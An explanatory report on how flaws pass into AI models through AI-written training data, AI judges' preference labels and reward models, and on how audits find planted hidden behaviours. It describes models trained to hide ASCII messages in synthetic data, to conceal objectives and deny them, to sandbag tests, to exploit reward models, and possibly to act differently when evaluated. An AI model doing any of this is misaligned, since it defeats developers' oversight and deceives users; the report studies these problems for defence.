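Comparing several teachers usually worked better. If teachers with different favourite animals would write the same list of numbers up to some point and then differ, the first token that differs carries information about the preference. Such tokens made up about 10% of the data. But an auditor needs a set of otherwise similar teachers with other preferences to find them. Data attribution needs less, but the auditor must still know which trait to look for.

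Madl asks whether an auditor could predict transfer before training the student. The proposed screen uses the quantities in the theorem. It calculates the student's first step, s, and the cosine of the angle between s and the teacher's change, d. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example with two weights it is

0.4 / (|s| · |d|) = 0.4 / (0.283 × 3.162) ≈ 0.45.

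Madl tried 54 kinds of random noise as inputs for the digit network. The rank correlation between this cosine and the student's accuracy on digits was about 0.95. The screen also made correct predictions about new kinds of noise. For one of them, rapidly varying noise, it predicted an accuracy of 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%, though Madl had expected little transfer.

The screen did not carry over to pretrained language models. In one experiment the teacher strongly favoured a single word, such as "seven", and Madl removed that word from everything the student imitated. The student's probability of saying it still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of related words such as "eight" and "nine", and because models represent related words in similar ways, learning to favour those words made "seven" more likely. This transfer doesn't depend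 on the starting weights, so a screen based on a shared start measures the wrong thing. An auditor can detect the transfer afterwards by looking for words that have become unusually likely, and can then correct the model's output layer.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, was harder to detect. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect after Madl removed the words that mark agreement and correction from its training. This trait passed through the network's inner layers, and the screen gave only a weak signal. Four audits failed to detect it in two model families. Madl concludes that no validated screen exists for any of the naturally occurring channels in the study, and warns that an audit designed for one channel can give false assurance about another.

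### Defences that don't depend on reading the data

Developers can limit a trait during training if they know which trait concerns them. Liu and colleagues measured how far a student model had moved in the direction of a trait and added a penalty to the loss when it moved too far. With ordinary training on numbers from a malicious teacher, a Qwen student gave malicious answers 29.55% of the time. The penalty reduced this to 6.45% and had little effect on the student's intended task.

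In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to find a trait that nobody has named. They have one teacher model write datasets for several tasks, train a copy of the base model on each, and compare the changes in the weights. The changes that come from task skills vary because each task calls for different skills, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should contribute about the same amount each time.

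Suppose four datasets produce changes of 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and 2, 2, 10 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, but the variances are 0.01 and 16. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and less than 0.4 for the skill, so the trait now stands out.

A developer can then strengthen this direction and see what changes. In Egan and colleagues' tests, strengthening it made the model mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. Removing it suppressed the preference and hardly affected the model's performance on the tasks. So far they have tested only animal preferences. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, and it can miss a trait that some datasets transmit much more strongly than others.

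Testing the teacher is simpler, because asking it about owls reveals a preference that its number lists don't show. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that writes the data and recording which model wrote what. The *Nature* paper likewise recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data came from. With such records, a developer who discovers a flaw in one model can find the text it wrote and every successor model trained on that text. The developer can also choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's, which prevented transfer in most of the experiments. Liu and colleagues found some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker.

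Testing the teacher works only if the test brings out the trait. The French-speaking teachers would have passed any test without female names in it, and Cloud and colleagues point out that a model may behave well only while someone is evaluating it. Records are also incomplete, because although a developer can log every text it asks a model to write, pages collected from the web are rarely labeled with the model that wrote them.

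## Preference labels and scores given by AI judges

A developer who trains a student model on no other model's text may still let a judge model decide which of the student's answers to reinforce. A judge's label can be as small as one bit, A or B. Developers can check the labels' format, their consistency and how often they match people's choices. But training on labels that pass these checks can still give the student a habit nobody intended.

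### How preference training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the original method in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect labels that record which of two answers is better, and use them to train a reward model that scores any answer. Finally, reinforcement learning makes answers with high rewards more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started.

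The reward model usually treats each label as a partly random choice. If answers A and B have rewards a and b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))).

For rewards of 2 and 1, this gives a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the probabilities fit the labels. A label records which answer won but not why. If the winning answers tend to be both more accurate and longer, the reward model may learn to reward accuracy, length or both.

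Newer methods skip some of these steps. DPO, the standard loss that DiscoPOP modified, needs no separate reward model. With GRPO, a judge model can score each group of answers directly.

Developers turned to judge models largely because of cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label. Lambert's figures for 2026 are about $1 or more for a human label and less than one cent for an AI label, so a million labels would cost around $1 million from people and less than $10,000 from a model. The approach became widely known through Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model chooses the answer that better fits a principle from a written list.

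*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example of preference labeling by an AI judge. The student model writes several answers to each prompt, and the open model gpt-oss-120b scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one in a DPO pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

People still label some of the data, and some developers send them the hardest cases. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels.

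### What checks of the labels can show

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judge models with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the strongest models of late 2026. Software could extract a valid verdict from 90.5% of the judges' outputs. When the order of the two answers was swapped, the judges kept their verdict only 65% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge kept it 87% of the time.

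Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators most often, on 68.8% of judgments. Always giving the most common human label would have scored 66.0%, mainly because people judged most pairs equally safe and equally truthful. The 68.8% is hard to interpret because two careful people might also disagree fairly often, and only one annotator labelled each pair before another person reviewed the label.

Asking an AI judge to explain its verdict doesn't reliably expose its mistakes. When a judge's verdict differed from the human label, people who read only the judge's explanation could identify the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human label 2%. Combining judges by majority vote didn't help either, because they made many of the same errors. The five best judges all gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons, and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge.

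A judge's rate of agreement with people is also weak evidence of whether its errors favour one kind of answer. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 50. A judge that makes 20 errors at random, ten in each half, chooses the longer answer 40 + 10 = 50 times. A judge that makes 20 errors, all in favour of the longer answer, chooses it 50 + 20 = 70 times. Both judges agree with people on 80 pairs, but only the second judge's labels train the student to write longer answers.

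The student's answers also change during training, so a check on old answers may not apply to new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge of creative writing agreed with 79% of held-out labels based on readers' votes. The paper points out that this doesn't show that the judge agrees with people about stories a model writes after training against it.

### An animal preference passed on through labels

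Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher model's favourite animal from lists of numbers the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had the student write the lists instead, so that the bias could come only from the labels.

The student and the judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. For each prompt, the student wrote five continuations of a short number list. The judge calculated the probability of each continuation twice, once with an instruction to love a particular animal and once with a neutral instruction. Its score was

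ln P(list, with the animal instruction) − ln P(list, with the neutral instruction).

The highest-scoring list became the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected answer. One student model trained on these pairs with DPO, and another trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A control student trained on pairs ranked by a neutral judge. All three then answered 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about their favourite animal.

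| Judge's animal | Original labels, compared with control | Swapped labels, compared with control | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

Magistrali and colleagues don't state the unit, which is probably percentage points of probability. The student with the original labels favoured the lion more than the student with swapped labels did on 96% of the questions. For the panda, the figure was 52%, close to chance. The margins of error cover only the choice of questions, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

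They also ran a second round, in which the trained students wrote new lists for the judge to label. With ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen lists alone, the total differences grew, for example from 2.26 to 3.72 for the lion. With DPO, the differences shrank from 13.34 to 8.24 for the cat, from 13.24 to 9.58 for the lion and from 1.36 to 0.18 for the panda. So the abstract's claim that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds holds only for ordinary fine-tuning, the weaker method.

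Most judges write a verdict rather than compare probabilities under two instructions. Magistrali and colleagues asked a judge to choose between two lists in text, with only its instruction biasing it, and the effect was reversed. The student with the original labels favoured the target animal more than the student with swapped labels did on only 0% of questions for the cat, 12% for the lion and 34% for the panda. A judge fine-tuned to have the preference did better for the lion and the panda but still failed for the cat.

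### Scores on the student's own answers

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested GRPO, in which the judge scores new answers throughout training. The students, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers under rules that excluded the animals' names. The reward was the log probability that the judge gave each list. Kim and Choi didn't subtract a neutral judge's score, so the signal from the animal was a very small part of the reward.

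The judge was usually the student's own base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal. Each student was paired with a second student that started from the same weights but learned from a judge that preferred a different animal. The pairing was necessary because training shifted both students' preferences for reasons unrelated to either animal, usually by more than the effect being measured.

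Two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals made 48 settings. Kim and Choi excluded two settings because too few of the student's lists followed the rules. In 17 of the remaining 46, the students moved towards their own judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about 5% of such findings should be false alarms. One more narrowly missed this threshold.

The shifts were small. Kim and Choi took the log ratio of the two animals' likelihoods and measured half the difference between the twins. A typical value was 0.035, which means the ratio itself differs between the twins by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one student gave sloths and lemurs equal probability, its twin would give them about 51.7% and 48.3%. Kim and Choi also sampled actual answers in twelve settings and saw a change in only two. Both changes were under one percentage point, and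 neither was significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Why a bias reaches some students

For an elephant judge and a tiger judge, write d for half the difference between their scores for a list, after GRPO has put each judge's scores on a common scale. A positive d means that the elephant judge over-scores the list relative to the tiger judge. Write k for how much reinforcing that list shifts the student towards elephants. With learning rate η, the first training step changes the preference by approximately

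η · sum of d · k over all the lists.

Since d averages zero, this sum is proportional to the covariance of d and k, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. The table compares two judges with equally strong biases.

| List | k | d with judge 1 | d with judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | −1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | −2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Sum of d · k | | 0.6 | 0 |

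Judge 1 moves the student towards elephants. Judge 2 over-scores the same two lists, but its effects cancel out. The formula describes only the first step, because k changes as the student learns.

A direct test supports this account. In two settings, Kim and Choi gave both twins the average of the two judges' scores, which removed d and kept the rest of the reward. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared.

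The over-scored lists had little to do with animals. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or numbers of a certain size. Judges told to hate the animal mostly showed the same bias in number size as judges told to love it, so the animal's name in the prompt probably caused much of the effect. Some of what passed to the students may therefore be a word association more than a preference.

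Kim and Choi also tried judges from the other model family and larger judges with 8 billion parameters. These judges were biased too, but they over-scored different lists. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting.

A different base model may not protect a student from deliberately selected data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers used a small Olmo model to pick 25,000 pairs from 740,000 in an existing preference dataset. They kept the pairs whose chosen answers became most likely, relative to the rejected ones, when the Olmo model was instructed to be sycophantic or misaligned. Compared with DPO on randomly selected pairs, DPO on these pairs strengthened the trait in every student model they tried. SALVE, the paper's method for finding such effects, detected them in the selected data.

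### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated their experiment with judges instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, while the twins' judges were instructed to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the 12 settings had 40 pairs of students.

Transfer was detectable during training in seven settings. It was still present at the end in six, but in two of those the effect was opposite to the judge's trait. For example, one student of a judge that favoured rudeness ended up leaning less towards rudeness than its twin. The strongest effect was in Qwen students that wrote invented words for a judge that favoured harshness. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities moved towards the judge's trait by at most one percentage point.

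The students answered questions about their own style, so the experiment doesn't show that any became ruder to users. But it suggests that judges could be screened by calculating the correlation between d and k before training. When Kim and Choi did this, the three settings with correlations closest to zero showed no transfer. The other nine began to move in the predicted direction, though some later reversed.

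In these experiments, as in the main results of Magistrali and colleagues, the judge's score came from its probabilities. Scores that the judge writes out may transmit less. But coarse scores alone wouldn't prevent transfer, because Kim and Choi found no detectable difference in the two settings they tried when they replaced the eight scores in a group with their ranks.

### Length, familiar style and flattery

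Ordinary biases are probably a bigger problem in practice, because they affect the answers that users read. In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparison, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. On overall quality, the gap was 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers also differ in content, so length alone may not explain these results.

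Many judges also favour their own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues measured a self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of twelve combinations of judge and related writer. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour student models trained on data from a related model. If a developer uses the same model to write training data and to judge the result, a higher score may partly reflect a familiar style.

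These biases vary from judge to judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones, and self-preference was inconsistent. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns against choosing a judge only by its agreement with people, because that agreement can hide such biases.

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, traced a bias toward shorter essays from a judge model's labels into a trained model. Qian wanted to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model's short Chinese essays sound less machine-written. The judge got all 16 answers right in a preliminary test, but it chose the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs where its verdict was consistent. After DPO on 240 pairs, the model's typical essay had 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300 and the original model wrote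 237.

Training only on pairs whose lengths were within 30 characters of each other still gave essays of 121 characters, perhaps because a conversational style tends to be brief. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen essays brought the length back to 156. These figures are from the paper's table, but its text gives 170 and 213. The developers of LLM-jp-4 also drop pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Qian's result suggests that such a filter may reduce a length bias without removing it.

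Sycophancy can grow in a similar way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of preference training that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and rescales the total to 1. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting the user earns 0. With β = 1, the share of agreeing answers rises to

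0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8) ≈ 40%.

In general, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(βr) among the original model's answers.

Shapira and colleagues contrast rewards learned from preference labels with rewards from unit tests or a proof checker. If a test or checker rewards wrong answers, its specification is faulty and someone can correct it. But a reward model that favours flattery may accurately reflect its labels.

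Written principles don't necessarily prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model labelled answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, but the reward model trained on those labels still rewarded sycophancy.

### Remedies and how to test them

The reward model in *From Constitutions to Control* adds up a separate amount for each behaviour on a named list, so a developer can see that sycophancy adds to the score and require its amount to be zero or negative. This works only for behaviours on the list. Most reward models have no such list, so developers have to correct the models' biases indirectly.

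Such corrections can go too far. In *BA-DPO* (2026), an existing method for reducing length bias removed most of the extra length that DPO had added, but left the model preferring shorter answers on the test pairs.

They can also replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for each token. Its answers became shorter as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Four runs without the penalty showed no such shift, so the penalty was the likely cause.

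Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that creates a new bias or goes too far. This is true even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known, because training can lead the model to write answers unlike any in the set. They found that none of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to confirm success. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different models, or to select the best answers from each, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

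## What tests of the finished model can catch

Software can find some faults in a corpus or an architecture before training, such as duplicate documents or a layer that leaks future tokens. Examining the finished model is the last chance to catch most other flaws in training text, preference labels and network designs. The chance of catching a flaw this way depends on when and how often it affects the model's answers.

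### Low scores, bad habits and rare conditions

Some flaws lower a benchmark score. If a cleaning program deleted every minus sign from a corpus, a model trained on it would probably do badly on a mathematics test. Developers can notice the drop only if it is larger than the benchmark's noise and they have another score to compare it with. If every corpus they try has the same fault, all their models do equally badly and the low score looks normal.

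Other flaws leave the scores unchanged but appear in ordinary use. A model that flatters its users can still get every multiple-choice question right. The compiler fault in Claude's token selection led users to complain, but Anthropic's evaluations showed no decline. People can find such flaws by reading everyday conversations, if they recognise them as flaws.

Flaws that appear only under rare conditions are the hardest to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide messages about the welfare of AI systems in their answers, but only when the models seemed to be writing synthetic data, which is text for training other models. The messages were in ASCII, a standard code that gives each character a number. The letters "AI" are 65 and 73, so a short message could fit in a list of numbers. A developer could ask such a model for a recipe and see nothing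 odd, then have it write a corpus and end up with thousands of hidden messages.

### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

Suppose a behaviour appears in a share p of a model's answers. One answer fails to show it with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers all fail to show it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n has to equal 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, which gives

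n ≈ 3/p.

| Rate of the behaviour | Answers needed for a 95% chance | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1% |

A developer who tests 10,000 answers will almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs in one answer in a million. If the model then gives 100 million answers a day, users will see that behaviour about 100 times a day.

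The grader also has to recognise the behaviour in the answers. If the grader recognises it only one time in ten, the number of answers needed rises tenfold, to about 30/p.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, and repeated answers to the same prompt are not. Suppose a flaw appears whenever a prompt has a certain feature, and 1% of prompts have that feature. A thousand different prompts would almost certainly include at least one with the feature. A hundred prompts with ten answers each also produce a thousand answers, but the chance that at least one of those prompts has the feature is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

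A bigger problem is that p is the rate on the test inputs, which can be far from the rate in use. Suppose a model inserts hidden messages half the time when someone asks it for training data, and 2% of its users' requests ask for that. The rate in use is 1%, so 300 ordinary requests would probably reveal the behavior. If the test contains no requests for training data, the rate there is zero, and no number of answers will reveal it. The same thing could happen if the model can tell when someone is evaluating it and behaves differently in those conversations.

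A tester who knew the condition would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of revealing this behaviour with five requests for training data. Nearly all the difficulty is in guessing what to ask, and sometimes it can't be overcome. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some planted behaviours can't be found efficiently by testing.

### Searching for a planted objective

To measure how well people and AI agents can guess what to ask a model, researchers plant a behaviour in one and have others look for it. The best-known example is Anthropic's auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and to hide this. Of the four teams that investigated it, the three that could examine its weights and search its training data found the objective, and the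 one that could only talk to the model did not.

In another game from 2025, which Sheshadri and colleagues also mention, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and talking to the models was again not enough.

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for AI agents to investigate. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained four copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to show each one. Two copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and two from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all four not to confess to the behaviour. A stricter version of this training also used confessions as examples of what not to do.

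The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In each run it wrote 25,000 tokens while questioning one of the 56 models, then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The table shows the average over all 56 models, with 16 runs on each.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
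| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal values meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words another model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

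Ordinary chat was enough to reveal behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion, which show in everyday answers, but it rarely revealed behaviours that appear only under a narrow condition. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. A tester using ordinary chat would have had to guess that condition. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, however, the invented users often claimed to be from Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

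Extra information sometimes made the investigator worse. Petri's reports came from 106 prepared scenarios, many of them about sabotage. With these reports, the investigator found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found an excessive concern for animals in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it asked far fewer questions of its own and often pursued ideas from the reports. The change meant to increase honesty also hurt the investigator's results, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

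Access to a model's internal values helped less than the 2025 game might suggest. On average, five tools that gave this access raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with the stricter training. The investigator may have been too weak to use what it saw. One tool showed that a model's internal values were related to the input formats of programming contests, a strong clue that the model had learned to fake solutions to programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Stronger agents would probably do better. The human teams in the 2025 game also had the training data, which none of these tools provided.

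On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Repeating the audit may not solve this, because the average combines easy and difficult behaviours. If every run had a 22.2% chance of success, ten runs would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.778^10) of succeeding at least once. But if the investigator found half of the behaviours in 44% of runs and never found the others, ten runs would still miss half.

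Ten runs would also produce a hundred guesses, and in a real audit somebody would have to check each one. In the experiment, the grader already knew the right answer. The investigator knew that every model had a hidden problem, so the success rates don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

It is unclear whether real flaws would be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind may leave unusually clear traces inside a model. A habit that developed gradually from billions of words could be more diffuse. But a model with an accidental flaw usually hasn't been trained to conceal it.

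### How much of the work AI does

These limits matter more as developers hand more of the work of building models to AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* bases the estimate on ratings by the company's own models. People still supervised the work. Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder, but writing code that a person requested and reviewed is not the same as leading research.

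Google DeepMind's October safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), was more cautious. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and concluded that some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. The following month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, describing AI systems' help in building their successors as a major factor in the lab's recent progress. Both statements could be true, since AI can do a lot of useful work on a project whose pace still depends on people and computing power.

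METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate is uncertain, because it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the grounds that it could help competitors.

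If new models do arrive twice as often, developers will have half as long to test each one, unless they delegate the testing too. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Their access would be more like that of the three successful teams in the auditing game than that of the fourth.

### Choosing which safety research to do

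Someone has to decide which flaws are worth looking for and which methods might find them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could make such choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. For each research question, four experienced researchers separately scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

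People often disagreed too. Before the discussions, they agreed about which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Estimated agreement rose to 68% for revised scores in which the researchers had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The benchmark therefore covers the clearer cases and can't measure how models would do on the many proposals experts disagree about.

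Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the strongest models at other work. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 points, so even the best result is only about two standard errors above chance. The small sample also makes it hard to rank the models, as Baig and colleagues acknowledge.

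Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If these 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, while guessing would get nine on average. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do worse when both proposals answer the same question because they give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, even though a proposal that fits its question perfectly can still be a poor experiment.

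### Why builder and tester may make the same mistakes

A weak tester is still useful if it catches what the builder overlooked. Suppose that a builder overlooks 10% of possible faults and a tester also overlooks 10%. If their oversights are unrelated, only 1% of the faults get past both. If the oversights have a correlation of ρ, the share is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

With ρ = 0.5 this comes to 5.5%, and with ρ = 1 it is 10%, which means that the tester adds nothing.

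Related models may overlook the same faults for several reasons. A model that writes a softmax kernel without handling rows shorter than a GPU's block may also leave those rows out of its tests. If two models learned from the same preference labels, the tester may rate the builder's flattery as politeness. The two models may also share a trait acquired through subliminal learning.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparison of judge models, the five best all gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons. If each had independently been wrong on 35% of them, all five would have been wrong on about 0.5%. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, but the gap is large. These companies train their models on much of the same web text, so a tester from another company reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

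Tests that don't rely on a model's opinion avoid much of this problem. A proof checker rejects an invalid step whichever model wrote it. No such checker exists for a habit such as flattery, but developers can have people read a random sample of the answers the AI tester passed. If the readers find no flaw in 300 answers, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed answers contain a flaw the readers would recognise.

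### What changes when AI makes the components

Developers judged corpora and architectures by outcomes long before AI systems made any. People wrote the web pages, chose the filters and designed the transformer, and nobody could compare the results with a specification. Much of the problem is the same for AI-made components, so it is fair to ask why they should cause more concern. Benchmark noise doesn't depend on who wrote the training text, and neither does the number of samples needed to see a rare behaviour. People can also hide things deliberately, as Thompson showed with his backdoored compiler.

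AI agents let developers make more components. If one component in 1,000 has a serious flaw that testing misses, a developer who makes 100 components can expect 0.1 such flaws, and one who makes 10,000 can expect ten. People also read a smaller share of the work when AI systems produce it. Agents can run more tests too, but this helps only if the extra tests cover new conditions.

Common origin probably matters more. Suppose 1,000 people each write part of a corpus, and each has a bias of size 1 in a random direction. Their average bias is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03. If one model with a bias of size 1 writes the whole corpus, nothing cancels and the average stays at 1. Human biases don't cancel completely, because people share languages, cultures and blind spots. But few human writers contributed more than a tiny part of a corpus, whereas a single model can now write text, label preferences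 and grade the results. An advantage of a common origin is that developers can question the model that wrote the text as often as they like.

Intent, if it exists, would make the largest difference to what tests can catch. Varied tests have some chance of finding an accidental flaw, but a model trying to preserve a flaw could make it appear only under conditions that the tests leave out. Researchers planted most of the examples of this so far. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and confirmed no instance of it. That is reassuring about those models in those situations, but it doesn't rule out sabotage under untested conditions, and developers have since released much stronger models.

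Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that if AI systems built their successors entirely by themselves, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we ..." (quoted in The Decoder). Growing frequency would at least make them easier to detect. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 answers has a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 answers. If its rate doubled with every generation of models, that chance would be 96% after five generations. But this assumes that the tests include the conditions that trigger the behaviour and that the tester still recognises it as a flaw. If each generation also tested the next, the tester might inherit the same flaw and stop reporting it.
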